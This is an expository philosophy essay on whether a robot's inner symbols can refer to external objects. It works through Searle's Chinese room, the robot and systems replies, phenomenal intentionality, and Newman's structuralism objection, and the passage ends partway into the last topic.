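# Can an agent's inner symbols refer to the outside world if it receives only coded sensor and motor signals?

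## What the problem is

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A thought about a cup has it, and so do a wish for rain, a map of Paris and the sentence "the cup is full". In this technical sense, intending to do something is only one of many states that have intentionality, alongside beliefs, hopes, loves and hatreds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and to the picture of the mind as a bow that can aim at different targets.

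Philosophers have long asked how a physical thing could come to have states that are about other things. Robots make the problem easier to state, because an engineer can list everything that goes into a robot's computer and everything that comes out, and both lists contain only numbers.

A computer is connected to a robot arm on a table and a camera above it. Thirty times a second, the computer receives a list of 300,000 numbers from the camera and sends the arm a list of seven, one for each joint. One of the computer's internal states, C, is usually active when a cup stands in front of the robot and usually inactive otherwise. When C is active, the arm tends to reach out and grip the cup's handle. An engineer watching this would probably label C "cup", but the computer receives only numbers. The problem is whether anything makes C refer to the cup, and if so, what.

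C is an inner symbol, meaning any reusable internal state that plays a role in an agent's processing, such as a token written in memory, a pattern of nerve activity, or a vector (a list of numbers) in a neural network. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) reserves "symbol" for tokens that belong to a system of explicit rules for combining them, and by that definition neural networks contain no symbols. The broader sense suits C better because the puzzle is the same however engineers built C.

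If C stands for cups, the relation between C and cups is called reference. C may also have a content, which is what it represents as being the case, for instance that a cup is within reach. A content can be true or false. The cup is distal, meaning that it is out in the world. The light it reflects onto the camera chip and the numbers the chip produces are proximal, meaning that they are effects of the cup at or near the sensors. C depends on the cup only through these proximal effects, so a good photograph of a cup at the right distance would activate C just as well.

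The ink marks "cup" are about cups because readers of English take them that way, so their intentionality, or aboutness, is derived from an interpreter. A reader's thought about a cup seems to need no interpreter, and philosophers call its intentionality original. Moisl, in *Original intentionality and linguistic meaning*, uses the thermostat as an everyday example of the derived kind. People say that it "wants" to keep the room at an even temperature, and the aboutness in that description comes from them. If C is about cups only because of the engineer's label, its intentionality is also derived. The harder question is whether C could still be about cups if the engineer died and the label were lost. Grounding is whatever would connect C to cups in that case.

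There is a reason to doubt that anything could make the robot's symbols refer to the outside world. A computer handles its tokens by their shape alone, in practice by patterns of voltage. Rules about shapes and their arrangement are syntax, while what the tokens stand for is semantics. A rule that replaces the pattern 0110 with 1001 works equally well whether the patterns stand for prices, chess pieces or nothing. Schweizer, in *Conceptual Inversion and the Symbol Grounding Problem*, describes the relation between syntax and semantics as one-to-many, since any formal system has arbitrarily many interpretations and no step of a computation depends on which of them its designer had in mind. Gödel's incompleteness proof, for example, takes a formal system meant to be about the natural numbers and reads it as being about its own formulas and proofs. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try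 to solve?* (2025) describes the traditional challenge as explaining how a system can acquire meaning for its symbols when the part that manipulates them is merely syntactic. The robot differs from a formal system on paper because its tokens have causes and effects outside the computer, through the camera and the arm. Much of the dispute is over how much this helps to give the tokens meaning.

### The signals and their code

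Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues, in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, put the robot's situation into a compact form. Let M be the motor signals that the computer sends out, S the sensor signals that it receives, and E the state of the environment. The motor signals set the posture of the body, and the posture and the environment together determine what the sensors deliver. Combining the two steps gives

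S = f(M, E)

The computer has access only to M and S, which make up the robot's interface. E lies outside that interface, and the computer isn't told what f is. If the cup and everything else on the table stay put while the arm and camera move, E is constant and f becomes a rule that gives the sensor signals for each motor signal. This rule is the sensorimotor law for that state of the environment, and it changes when someone moves the cup. The formula ignores delays, such as the time a real arm takes to move. Philipona and colleagues adopt this restriction for simplicity and say their approach extends to laws that vary over time.

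The mapping from states of the world and body to the signals that arrive is the encoding, and it is largely arbitrary. Another manufacturer's camera might send the pixels in a different order, report darkness where this one reports brightness, or blend all the numbers together. Let h be any such scrambling, with the single restriction that it is invertible, so that some procedure h⁻¹ recovers the original list exactly. The computer now receives

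S′ = h(S) = h(f(M, E))

The scrambling destroys no information. Suppose the computer obtained C from the original sensor signals using a function g, so that C = g(S). With the scrambled camera, it can use g(h⁻¹(S′)) instead, and C will be active on exactly the same occasions as before. Finding this new function might take far more data and computing, even though S′ carries the same information about the cup as S.

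So no number in the list has a meaning of its own. A value of 212 in the four-thousandth place might come from a bright patch, a dark patch or a mixture of every patch in view. Any invertible h does preserve the pattern of sameness and difference. If two situations give equal readings under one code, they give equal readings under all of them. Philipona and colleagues illustrate this with a light sensor in a world that contains a single point of light. The readings depend on how the sensor is built, but the physics makes them equal everywhere on a sphere around the light, whichever sensor is used.

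A human brain is in the same position. *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016) begins from the observation that brains sit in the dark inside the skull, with signals coming in and going out. Light stops at the retina, and the optic nerve carries a train of impulses much like those that travel along the nerve from the ear. Yet nearly everyone believes that people think about cups. So if receiving only coded signals counts against the robot, it also counts against people. Anyone who holds that people's thoughts refer to the world but the robot's symbols don't has to find some other difference between them, perhaps in what brains are made of, how they came to be, or what they do with the signals.

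### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Someone who asks whether C "really" refers to the cup may be asking whether C refers to anything at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the representational status question, or the status question for short. In a weak sense of "represent", the answer is trivially yes, so the question is whether C represents anything in a stronger sense. As Schweizer points out, one may say that the metal strip in a thermostat represents the room's temperature and mean only that the two are correlated and that the description is convenient. Nobody can be mistaken about what the strip "really" represents in this weak sense, because there is no further fact to be mistaken about.

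The content question is what makes C refer to the cup and not to something else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of what makes a thought of horses about horses and not about sheep. The alternatives to the cup are harder to rule out than sheep, because they are present whenever a cup stands in front of the robot. They include the near side of the cup, a handle that the gripper can hold, a certain pattern of light on the chip, and a certain family of number lists in the computer. C correlates with all of these, and correlation by itself does not determine which one C refers to.

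In poor light, a bowl sometimes activates C, and the arm reaches for a handle that is not there. The engineer would call this misrepresentation. But if C refers to whatever activates it, then C refers to cups-or-bowls and no error has occurred. Many philosophers regard the capacity for error as essential to representation, so an answer to the content question has to distinguish correct activations of C from mistaken ones without relying on what the engineer wants C to refer to.

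A further question, the knowledge question, is whether the robot can know what C refers to. The engineer can compare the readout of C with the cup itself. The robot can compare C only with its other inner states, and what those refer to is just as much in doubt.

Even if the robot cannot tell what C refers to, it takes a further argument to show that C refers to nothing. A frog that snaps at a fly presumably has a visual state about the thing in front of it, but presumably has no opinion on what that state refers to. The philosopher John Searle (1980) draws this distinction in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. When a computer prints "4" in answer to a sum, he says, its symbols have no interpretation for it to know, so its trouble is not a missing piece of knowledge. This is a negative answer to the status question, which is whether the symbols refer at all. But his wording, that they have none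 "as far as the computer is concerned", shows how easy it is to return to the knowledge question, which is whether the computer can tell what they refer to.

All three differ from the ordinary sceptical question of whether an outside world exists. A sceptic who doubts that there is a cup on the table already has a thought about cups and asks whether it is true. The puzzle about C is more basic, because it concerns what would give C a content that could be true or false. It is just as pressing when nobody doubts that the cup exists, since the engineer can have a hand on the cup and still not know what makes C about it.

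### Where the debate comes from

The modern discussion starts with Franz Brentano, who took the idea of aboutness, or intentionality, from medieval philosophy and made it central to his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* in 1874. The Stanford Encyclopedia identifies three theses there. The first is that mental states are directed towards things other than themselves. The second is that the objects of these states have what Brentano called intentional inexistence, which may mean that the object exists in the mind, that it need not exist at all, or both. The third is that all mental phenomena, and no physical ones, have intentionality.

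In 1911 Brentano added that for one thing to cause another, both must exist, but a person can think of something that does not exist. Suppose someone smashes the cup while the robot's back-up routine is still keeping C active during a search. If C can be about a cup at all, it should still be able to be about one then. A causal link between C and a cup now on the table therefore cannot fully explain what C is about, although a link to past cups might be part of the explanation.

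If no physical phenomenon has intentionality, then the robot's state C is not about anything, because C is physical. The same would be true of a pattern of nerve impulses. Philosophers who take minds to be part of the physical world cannot accept that, and many of them have spent the past half-century trying to show how a purely physical system could have states about other things. Fred Dretske, a leading figure in this work, described the task as baking "a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour".

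Searle's 1980 paper brought the issue to artificial intelligence. He imagined himself following rules for Chinese characters that he could not read, and argued that no program is enough for understanding and that a robot's camera and motors would only supply more characters. Ten years later, Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He called this the symbol grounding problem and proposed to solve it by tying symbols to sensory categories that the system learns. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad's objection applies only to symbolic AI, which is built from explicit rules, while Searle's also applies to neural networks. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) still lists symbol grounding among the constraints that a generally intelligent system must meet.

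Current answers differ mainly over what connects C to the cup. Searle holds that the connection depends on the physical powers of the brain, and that only a machine with equivalent powers could have original intentionality. Harnad holds that it depends on learned detectors that pick out cups from their effects on the sensors. On causal and informational theories, C refers to whatever reliably causes it, or to whatever it carries information about. On teleological theories, C's reference also depends on what selection or learning shaped it to do. On action-based theories, it depends mainly on what C leads the robot to expect, such as resistance when the gripper closes. Some of these views are forms of externalism, on which reference depends partly on things outside the agent, so two physically identical robots could have C-states that refer to different things.

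Others doubt that there is a connection to find. Some argue that the relations among inner states can never single out one set of referents, because too many sets fit them. Daniel Dennett rejects any sharp line between original and derived intentionality, arguing that natural selection produced the supposedly original kind. He treats talk of aboutness as a stance that helps predict what a system will do. Schweizer goes further and denies that people or machines have original intentionality. On his view, neither C nor the engineer's thought of the cup has any special aboutness.

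## Searle's case that sensors and motors add only more symbols

The best-known argument that the robot's state C does not refer to cups comes from Searle. His target in 1980 was software. At Yale, Roger Schank's group had written programs that answered questions about short stories using stored information about such things as restaurants. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, although this is not stated in the story. Some researchers believed that such programs literally understood the stories. In *Can Computers Think?* (1984), Searle attributes to Herbert Simon the view that machines able to think already existed. Searle used the name "strong AI" for the general position that a computer with the right program has a mind, whatever the computer is made of.

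Searle imagines himself in the computer's place, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by their shapes. The rules tell him which characters to pass out in response to the ones that come in. The people outside call one batch a "story", another "questions", and the sheets he returns "answers", but he does not know this. With a good enough rule book, his answers read like a native speaker's, yet he still does not understand a word of Chinese. He does everything a computer does when it runs the program, so he concludes that running the program is not enough for understanding.

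### The man in the robot's head

Critics at Yale suggested that the room lacked a body. They said that a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, able to walk about, hammer nails and eat, would understand, even if Schank's program did not. Anderson (2005), in *John Searle's Chinese Room Argument*, explains why many people find this robot reply convincing. A computer on a desk may write fluent paragraphs about pigs yet fail to register a pig placed on its keyboard. If a robot goes to a farm and names the pigs correctly, a causal chain runs from the pigs through its camera to its use of the word. This reply applies externalism to a machine, and if it is right, C could refer to cups in the same way.

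Searle argues that anyone who offers the robot reply tacitly gives up strong AI, because bringing in causal relations with the outside world means admitting that manipulating formal symbols is not enough. He also gives a new version of the room, in which the man sits inside the robot's head with more rules to follow. Some of the Chinese characters the man receives come from the robot's camera, and some of those he hands out make its motors move its arms and legs. He knows neither fact and still only matches shapes with shapes. "I am the robot's homunculus," Searle writes, but unlike the little man of older theories of perception, he has no idea what is going on. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only as its wiring and program make it move. The man lacks the relevant states too, since he does not see what is in front of the camera or intend to raise the arm.

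With the robot arm and the cup, the man would receive 300,000 numerals for each camera image and write down seven, one for each joint. Following the rules, he would tick a box marked C whenever a cup stood in front of the camera, without knowing that the box had anything to do with cups. In Anderson's example, a camera codes the outline of a pig as 1s on a background of 0s. The man never sees the rows laid out as a picture. He gets three strings of 0s, then a string of 0s with a run of 1s in the middle, and he can't tell that these are a different kind of input from the strings that encode a question in English.

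Searle's charge that the robot reply gives up strong AI is fair, but it doesn't show that the robot's symbols fail to refer. The philosopher Tim Crane accepts the charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he agrees that the room by itself cannot understand Chinese, thinks that meaning might begin to arise once the outside world affects the room, and grants that thinking is then more than symbol manipulation. Someone can likewise hold that C refers to cups in a machine with a camera and an arm without believing that the program alone makes it refer. Searle's case against the robot therefore depends on his argument about the man in the robot's head.

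### The argument in premises

In 1984 Searle restated his case as a short deduction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in this form:

1. Programs are purely formal (syntactic).
2. Human minds have mental contents (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantic content nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore, programs by themselves are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

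The reasoning is valid, or close enough, provided that anything that counts as a mind must have contents. The premises need more care.

A program is purely formal if "program" means the written instructions. But as Daniel Dennett points out, a printout of those instructions cannot even add. A computer running the program is a physical system in which voltages cause other voltages. David Chalmers illustrates the difference with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The argument fails because following a recipe involves flour and an oven. Running a program likewise involves a machine with causal powers that the written instructions lack.

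Searle anticipated something like this and argued that any causal powers a machine has beyond producing the next step of the program are irrelevant, because the same program could run on something without them. His examples include water pipes and a computer that Joseph Weizenbaum described, built from toilet paper and small stones. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that only the program matters, but it works less well for the robot. If we replaced the robot's chip with pipes that ran the same program and were still connected to the camera and the arm, cups would still activate C, and C would still make the gripper close on a handle. The links between C and cups survive every change of material that leaves the robot working, so the fact that the material can be changed does not show that the links are irrelevant.

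In the 1990s Searle went further and argued that computation is not a physical fact at all. He said an observer can assign a computational description to anything, and that some pattern of molecules in a wall matches the structure of the word processor WordStar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland replied that to run a program, a system must also be such that it would have gone through different steps if it had received different inputs. The wall doesn't meet this condition, but the robot does, because C would have stayed inactive if the table in view had been empty.

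Searle hardly treats the claim that minds have contents as a premise. In his 1990 restatement, reproduced by the MIT Open Learning Library, he calls it a reminder of something obvious. Most of his critics accept it. Dennett and Schweizer doubt original intentionality, so they accept the claim only in a sense that would let machines have contents too.

The remaining premise is that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. Searle calls this a "simple logical truth" in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*. It has some support from logic, where interpreting a formal system is a separate step. But Searle conflates it with the claim that syntax and semantics are different things, which is true by definition. Two properties can be different even when having one guarantees having the other. For example, every triangle with three equal sides also has three equal angles. William Rapaport has long argued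 that a rich enough syntactic network, in which words link to concepts that are themselves bits of syntax, would amount to understanding. Rapaport may well be wrong, but Searle can't show that by definition and has to rely on the Chinese room.

Even if every premise is true, Searle's conclusion is only about programs *by themselves*, and the robot is a program with a camera, an arm and a history of dealings with cups. To extend it to the robot, he would need the stronger premise that syntax together with causal links to the world is still not sufficient for content. His only support for that premise is the man in the robot's head, who processes everything without understanding any of it, so the extension depends on what the man's ignorance shows.

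### Whose ignorance matters

The man does the job of one component, the processor. The most common objection to Searle, the systems reply, is that understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rule book, notes and stored characters, not to the processor. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rule book, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in him, and he still understands no Chinese. Searle infers that the system doesn't either, "because the system is just a part of him".

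That inference is weak, because parts of a person can do things that the person can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Jack Copeland, who suggests that modules in people's brains solve tensor equations so that people can catch cricket balls, though most cricketers couldn't solve one if asked. Dennett complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle kept missing the point about the larger system. The claim is that the whole system has powers the man lacks, not that the bits of paper give him new ones.

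Searle has a better argument against the systems reply. If the right inputs and outputs with a program in between are enough for understanding, then stomachs may understand, since one can describe digestion as information processing. He says the characters are information only to the people outside the room, so one can't distinguish the room from the stomach by saying that it takes in information rather than food. Causal links with the world aren't enough to answer this argument, because hamburgers also have reliable effects on stomachs. If C refers to cups and no state of the stomach refers to hamburgers, defenders of the robot must say whether the difference lies in the kind of link or in what the system does with it.

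Other critics agree that neither the man nor the man-plus-paper understands, but propose that running the program creates a further mind. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), calls the man who has memorised the rules Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out Dr. Jekyll. Hyde knows no Chinese, but Jekyll does, given certain other conditions. This view later became known as the virtual mind reply, and David Cole developed it by imagining conversations with the room. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be true of Searle, because he is not their author. A single program might also answer in Chinese with one set of memories and in Korean with another, with each speaker denying any knowledge of the other's language.

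If someone asked the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might reply that it sees its old friend Shakey. If someone telephoned Searle inside the robot's head and asked what he sees, he would report the same four walls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that if the robot smashed up much of Tokyo while Searle followed his instructions, nobody would convict him of homicide. These cases do show that whoever sees and acts, if anyone does, is not Searle.

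Searle's critics don't show that there is an understander other than the man in the room. Roger Penrose, who imagines the population of India doing the calculations, finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding would accompany them without affecting anyone's awareness. Searle says that his critics simply assume an understander because the answers are good, and he is right that good answers don't establish one. But the man's report that he understands nothing doesn't rule one out.

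The man's report is even weaker evidence on the question about C. He says he doesn't know what the ticks in box C stand for, but they could still stand for something. Searle claims that they stand for nothing, and the only evidence for this in the thought experiment is that the man can't say what they stand for. Dennett similarly thinks that Searle has confused deriving semantics from syntax with deriving "the consciousness of semantics" from it.

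### Is the man the wrong kind of link?

Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the view that thinking is computation over inner symbols, agreed with Searle in 1980 that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he replied that a computer might still have beliefs about the world if the right causal connections joined its symbols to things, and that a man sitting in the robot's head is not the right connection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor accused Searle of showing that one odd connection fails and inferring that none could succeed. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew what the right connection was, and he later worked for years on a theory of it.

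The man seems to be an adequate causal link between cups and ticks. He is slow but reliable, and when a cup is put in front of the camera, he makes a tick appear in box C. In 1991 Fodor proposed that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next effect, with no people in between. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" criticism he had met, since it implied that a man who deliberately carries out every step of a program is not carrying out the program. Fodor's side would do better to accept the man as a good link and conclude that the ticks refer to cups, even though the man doesn't know that they do.

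Searle replied to Fodor that symbols and causes alone are not enough for meaning. Suppose that egg foo yung reliably causes a certain character to reach the man. If nothing else happens, he still can't tell what the character means. If the dish also gives him a visual experience of it or a belief about it, he may learn the meaning. But then, Searle argues, the aboutness comes from the experience or belief, and the cause matters only because it produced them.

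The first half of the dilemma again depends on the assumption that a symbol refers only if somebody in the system can tell what it refers to. This assumption leads to a regress. To know that the character stands for egg foo yung, the man must be able to think about egg foo yung. His thought is also an inner state, and something must make it about the dish. If that takes further knowledge, the explanation never ends. Otherwise, some inner states refer without anyone first knowing what they refer to, and C might be one of them. Searle can stop the regress by saying that a conscious thought is about its object by its own nature, which is close to the position he later took. But then what the system lacks is consciousness, and the man's failure to read Chinese only draws attention to that lack.

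Two other critics question the man's role in different ways. Crane thinks that if the man memorised the rules and began to act among Chinese people, he would probably soon realise what the symbols mean. This is plausible because the man already has eyes and a human mind, so we can infer little from it about a computer that starts with neither. Margaret Boden objects to looking for understanding in the man at all. She argues that people, not brains, understand English and see bean sprouts, although brains make this possible. Expecting the robot's stand-in brain to understand therefore confuses what causes intelligence with what has it. She also holds that a program is more than syntax because it makes a machine do things, which gives it "a toehold in semantics". That toehold is small, because an instruction might mean "copy this value" because of what the machine does with it, while the value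 is still about nothing. Boden relies on a robot's wider causal powers to explain how its symbols could refer to things like hamburgers.

### The same argument about neurons

The most serious difficulty for Searle is that brains also run on uninterpreted signals. He himself discusses a version of this objection, in which a program simulates every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story. His critics asked why we should say that the speaker understands the story if the machine doesn't, when the two are doing the same thing at the level of the synapses. Ray Kurzweil later argued that Searle's reasoning would also imply that human brains understand nothing, because they work by changing the concentrations of neurotransmitters, which have no meaning in themselves.

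The objection is clearest if the man sits inside the engineer's skull, where the optic nerve enters the brain. He receives lists of impulses, consults rules that describe how her neurons would have responded, and sends impulses down her spinal cord. Nobody has told him that some of the impulses come from eyes or that others will close a hand, so the lists are as meaningless to him as the numbers from the camera were. Yet her neurons received nothing more than he does. If his ignorance shows that signals of this sort can't support reference to a cup, then her thoughts never referred to cups, even when her own neurons were processing the signals. But her thoughts did refer to cups, so the man's ignorance doesn't show that such signals can't support reference in the robot either.

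Searle might answer that putting the man in her skull removes whatever made her thoughts refer. Perhaps it does, but then the signals were not the problem. One argument against the robot is that its symbols can't be about anything outside because it gets only coded signals. That argument applies to every brain, so it would also show that people's thoughts can't be about the outside world. Searle intended a different argument, that formal rules produce everything that happens inside the robot and are not enough for reference. This argument doesn't count against people as long as brains do something besides run a program. So his remark that sensors supply only more symbols gives no independent reason to deny that the robot's symbols refer.

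Searle's remarks about lifelike robots and dogs have the same problem. He says that if a robot behaved just like a person, people would rightly credit it with intentionality until they learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour. They would then regard it as an ingenious dummy. They credit dogs with intentionality because they can't otherwise make sense of what dogs do and because dogs have eyes, noses and skin like their own. But a complete neuroscience would presumably explain everything a dog does in terms of impulses and chemistry, without mentioning bones or cats, and nobody would conclude that dogs had never wanted a bone. So explaining the robot's behaviour by its internal workings, without mentioning what the behaviour is about, can't be enough to show that it lacks intentionality. For Searle, the difference must come from what dogs and people are made of.

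### What "causal powers" leaves open

In *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, a lecture for BBC radio, Searle (1984) argues that mental processes are ordinary biology, caused by the behaviour of the brain's elements and realised in the structure those elements make up. To show that simulating a brain would not produce understanding, he imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy the pattern of firing and leave out the brain's power to produce intentional states. He compares this to a computer simulation of a rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet, and a simulation of lactation, which no one expects to produce milk.

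Searle allows that materials other than neurons could produce intentionality. Martians might have it with brains made of something else, and people might one day build a machine that has it. He says that which substances have the right powers is an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll.

In the original room, Searle could report that he understood no Chinese, but the pipes example relies on the reader sharing his sense that plumbing can't understand. That sense may be unreliable for very large or very slow systems. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare it to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no light, and concluding that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but their frequency is far too low to see. The delay in Searle's robot would be extreme. The camera on the robot arm delivers nine million numbers a second,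 and a man who read one number a second without sleeping would need about 104 days to get through one second of input. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argues that speed is essential to intelligence, since a creature that works out what is happening months too late is no longer dealing with its surroundings. Tim Maudlin disagrees, and he seems right on the narrower question of meaning, because people would not have to conclude that they had never understood their own languages if faster-thinking aliens turned up.

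A larger gap is that Searle never says what the powers are. In the summary of his 1980 paper, he writes that any mechanism able to produce intentionality must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and he calls this a trivial consequence of his view. It is trivial because "equal" means equal in the ability to produce intentionality. Chemists can find out whether an unfamiliar leaf photosynthesises by measuring the sugar it makes, but Searle offers no comparable test for intentionality, and he has ruled out behaviour as one. His claim that water pipes lack the powers therefore has no evidence apart from the intuition.

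Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle with a thought experiment in which someone's brain cells are replaced, one at a time, with chips that respond to every input just as the cells did. The person would go on talking as before but, Pylyshyn said, on Searle's view would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". In a version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a disease destroys Otto's neurons, and surgeons replace them with artificial ones that Searle controls by radio from his room, following rules. It would be absurd to say that Otto's words had lost their meaning after one replacement, but once all the neurons are artificial, Otto is the robot with a man in its head. Searle would have to say that meaning fades or vanishes along the way, although nothing Otto did or said would reveal it. He could accept that without contradiction.

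It is also not obvious that reference is like lactation. An artificial heart made of plastic and metal pumps real blood, because being a pump depends on what a thing does and hardly at all on its material. Chalmers argues more generally that a simulation of something is a real instance of it when the property in question depends only on how the parts are organised. Lactation does not meet this condition, though on many views calculation does. Searle assumes that reference is like lactation in this respect. He may be right, but the comparison only illustrates his view and gives no independent reason to hold it.

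If a system could behave exactly like one that understands without understanding anything, then natural selection, which acts on behaviour, could not have favoured understanding. Genuine reference would be a by-product that made no difference to survival. Searle might say that, in animals, the way of producing the behaviour that needed the fewest resources happened to produce understanding too. That is possible, but reference would still contribute nothing to behaviour that a mere simulation could not.

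Finally, the appeal to causal powers does not help answer the content question. Even if neuroscientists found the special property and showed that the engineer's brain has it and the computer lacks it, they would not have explained why her thought is about the cup rather than its near side or the pattern of light on her retina.

### Consciousness as the source of aboutness

Searle's later writings fill part of this gap. By 2010 he was saying that the Chinese room shows programs to be insufficient for "consciousness or intentionality", though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support the addition of consciousness. In his later view, a state has original intentionality only if it is conscious or could become so. Terry Horgan (2013) similarly thinks the real lesson of the room is that original intentionality requires "internal states with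 intrinsic phenomenal character that is inherently intentional". Phenomenal character is what an experience is like for the one who has it. Harnad has also argued that a robot with grounded symbols would still lack the feeling of understanding.

Recent AI has made the argument more topical without settling it. Schank, whose programs provoked it, said in 2015 that no computer can "understand when you tell it something". The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2024 exchange in which ChatGPT generated the statement that it understood English. A few questions later, it generated the statement that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. Neither statement is good evidence of whether it understood anything, since a system trained on human writing could produce both either way.

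The general view that experience is the source of aboutness is called phenomenal intentionality. Horgan and John Tienson defended it in 2002, Uriah Kriegel in a 2011 book and Angela Mendelovici in a 2018 book. The example of the man in the room helps show its appeal. He experiences an English sentence slipped under the door as meaningful, but a Chinese one only as a set of shapes. He experiences this difference before he answers, and would do so even if he never answered.

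The view also offers an answer to the content question. When the engineer looks at the cup, she seems to be aware of a solid object with a handle and an unseen far side, not of a pattern of light on her retina or a train of impulses, although these correlate with her state just as well. Correlation alone doesn't determine whether her state represents the cup or one of these, but her experience appears to. Horgan and Tienson also argue that two creatures whose experiences matched throughout their lives would share a basic kind of content whatever lay outside them. Mendelovici adds cases in which causal theories seem to give the wrong content. A red cup, for example, looks as if a simple, uniform quality covers its surface, but the visual system responds to a complicated tendency to reflect some wavelengths more than others.

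Supporters also point out that, after decades of work, no purely causal account of reference has won general agreement. A contributor to the online discussion *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* shares their doubts about such accounts but judges that this record of failure is not a very strong argument by itself. That seems fair, because nobody has a working theory of how physical processes give rise to experience either, so explaining aboutness by experience replaces one unsolved problem with another.

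Unconscious thought is a difficulty for this view. A woman in dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and much visual processing guides the hand without ever becoming conscious. Searle says that such states are about something only if they could become conscious. But while the woman sleeps, her belief exists only as a neural structure that can produce a conscious thought about Paris. If that capacity already makes the structure about Paris, then a state can be about something without being an experience. Kriegel proposes instead that an unconscious state has whatever content an ideal conscious interpreter would assign to it. Such an interpreter might also assign a content to C, and C would then be about cups in the same sense as the sleeper's belief is about Paris. Mendelovici is more willing to deny that much unconscious processing has this kind of intentionality at all.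 That position is consistent, but it implies that the system guiding the hand refers to cups in no better sense than the robot does.

A person's experience can also differ from his use of words, at least in imagination. Suppose someone asks a man for the sum of 5 and 7, and he answers 12. His brain was in the right computational state for that question, but he consciously heard and understood a question about 10 and 14. If experience fixes content, he was thinking about 10 and 14 and gave a wrong answer that happened to fit the real question. Followers of Wittgenstein conclude from cases like this that the inner experience is irrelevant to content, since people teach and correct one another's language by overt responses. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality could reply that the case is too strange to guide our judgment, or that he did think of the wrong numbers. Intuitions about the case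 do not clearly favour either side.

The hardest problem here is reference to a particular thing. If the engineer sees one of two identical cups on identical tables, her experience would be just the same if someone had swapped it for the other. So the character of her experience can't determine which cup she is thinking of, but at most that she is thinking of something that looks like this. Horgan and Tienson allow that reference to particular individuals, and to natural kinds such as water, also depends on the thinker's surroundings. Searle tried to keep everything that determines reference inside the experience by including the cause in its content. On his account, the engineer's experience represents roughly that there is a cup there which is causing this very experience. That singles out one cup, but only because that cup, and not its twin, is in fact causing the experience. The causal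 connection outside her head therefore helps determine which cup she refers to, and a connection of that sort also runs from the cup on the table to C.

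## The case that structure alone cannot fix reference

Suppose the robot has watched and handled the things on its table for years, and its computer now holds a model that perfectly predicts which sensor signals would follow any motor signals it might send. C is one of thousands of inner symbols in this model, and each bears definite relations to the others. Two arguments, one from 1928 and one from the late 1970s, show that a great many assignments of things to symbols fit this whole pattern of relations as well as the one that assigns cups to C. The pattern alone therefore does not determine that C refers to cups.

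### Russell's structures and Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell held that perception reveals only the structure of the outside world. He assumed that when two things look or sound different to someone, different stimuli have reached that person's eyes or ears. A listener who hears a scale can therefore infer that the stimuli form a series, but not what they are like in themselves. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician Max Newman compared this limited knowledge to what one could tell a blind man about a picture. The robot with the scrambled camera is in a similar position.

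Newman found the view attractive but argued that knowledge of structure alone amounts to almost nothing. He starts from a definition in which two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one, so that members of the first system stand in its relation exactly when their partners stand in the relation of the second. For example, a map of who knows whom could have a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two acquaintances. The map has the same structure as the group of people, even though dots and lines are nothing like people and acquaintance.

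Suppose that Ann knows Ben, Ben knows Carla, Carla knows Dan, Dan knows Ann, and no other two of them have met. Their acquaintance forms a ring. To find a relation with the same structure among a cup, a ball, a lamp and a spoon, one can proceed as follows:

1. Pair Ann with the cup, Ben with the ball, Carla with the lamp and Dan with the spoon.
2. Call two objects "linked" if the people paired with them know each other.
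3. The cup is then linked to the ball, the ball to the lamp, the lamp to the spoon and the spoon to the cup, with no other links.

Two people know each other exactly when their objects are linked, so the structures are the same. These steps require only that there be four objects. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, gives the general proof that any number of relations can be copied in this way onto any collection with enough members.

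A collection of three objects illustrates the result. A two-place relation among them either holds or fails for each of nine ordered pairs, so there are 2⁹, or 512, such relations. All 512 exist among any three objects. Someone who learns only that three hidden objects stand in *some* relation with a certain pattern therefore learns at most that there are three objects.

Newman applied this to Russell. If people know only the structure of the outside world, then they know only that some relation gives it that structure. Any world with the right number of things in it has such a relation. So perception could teach people only that the world exists and how many things it contains.

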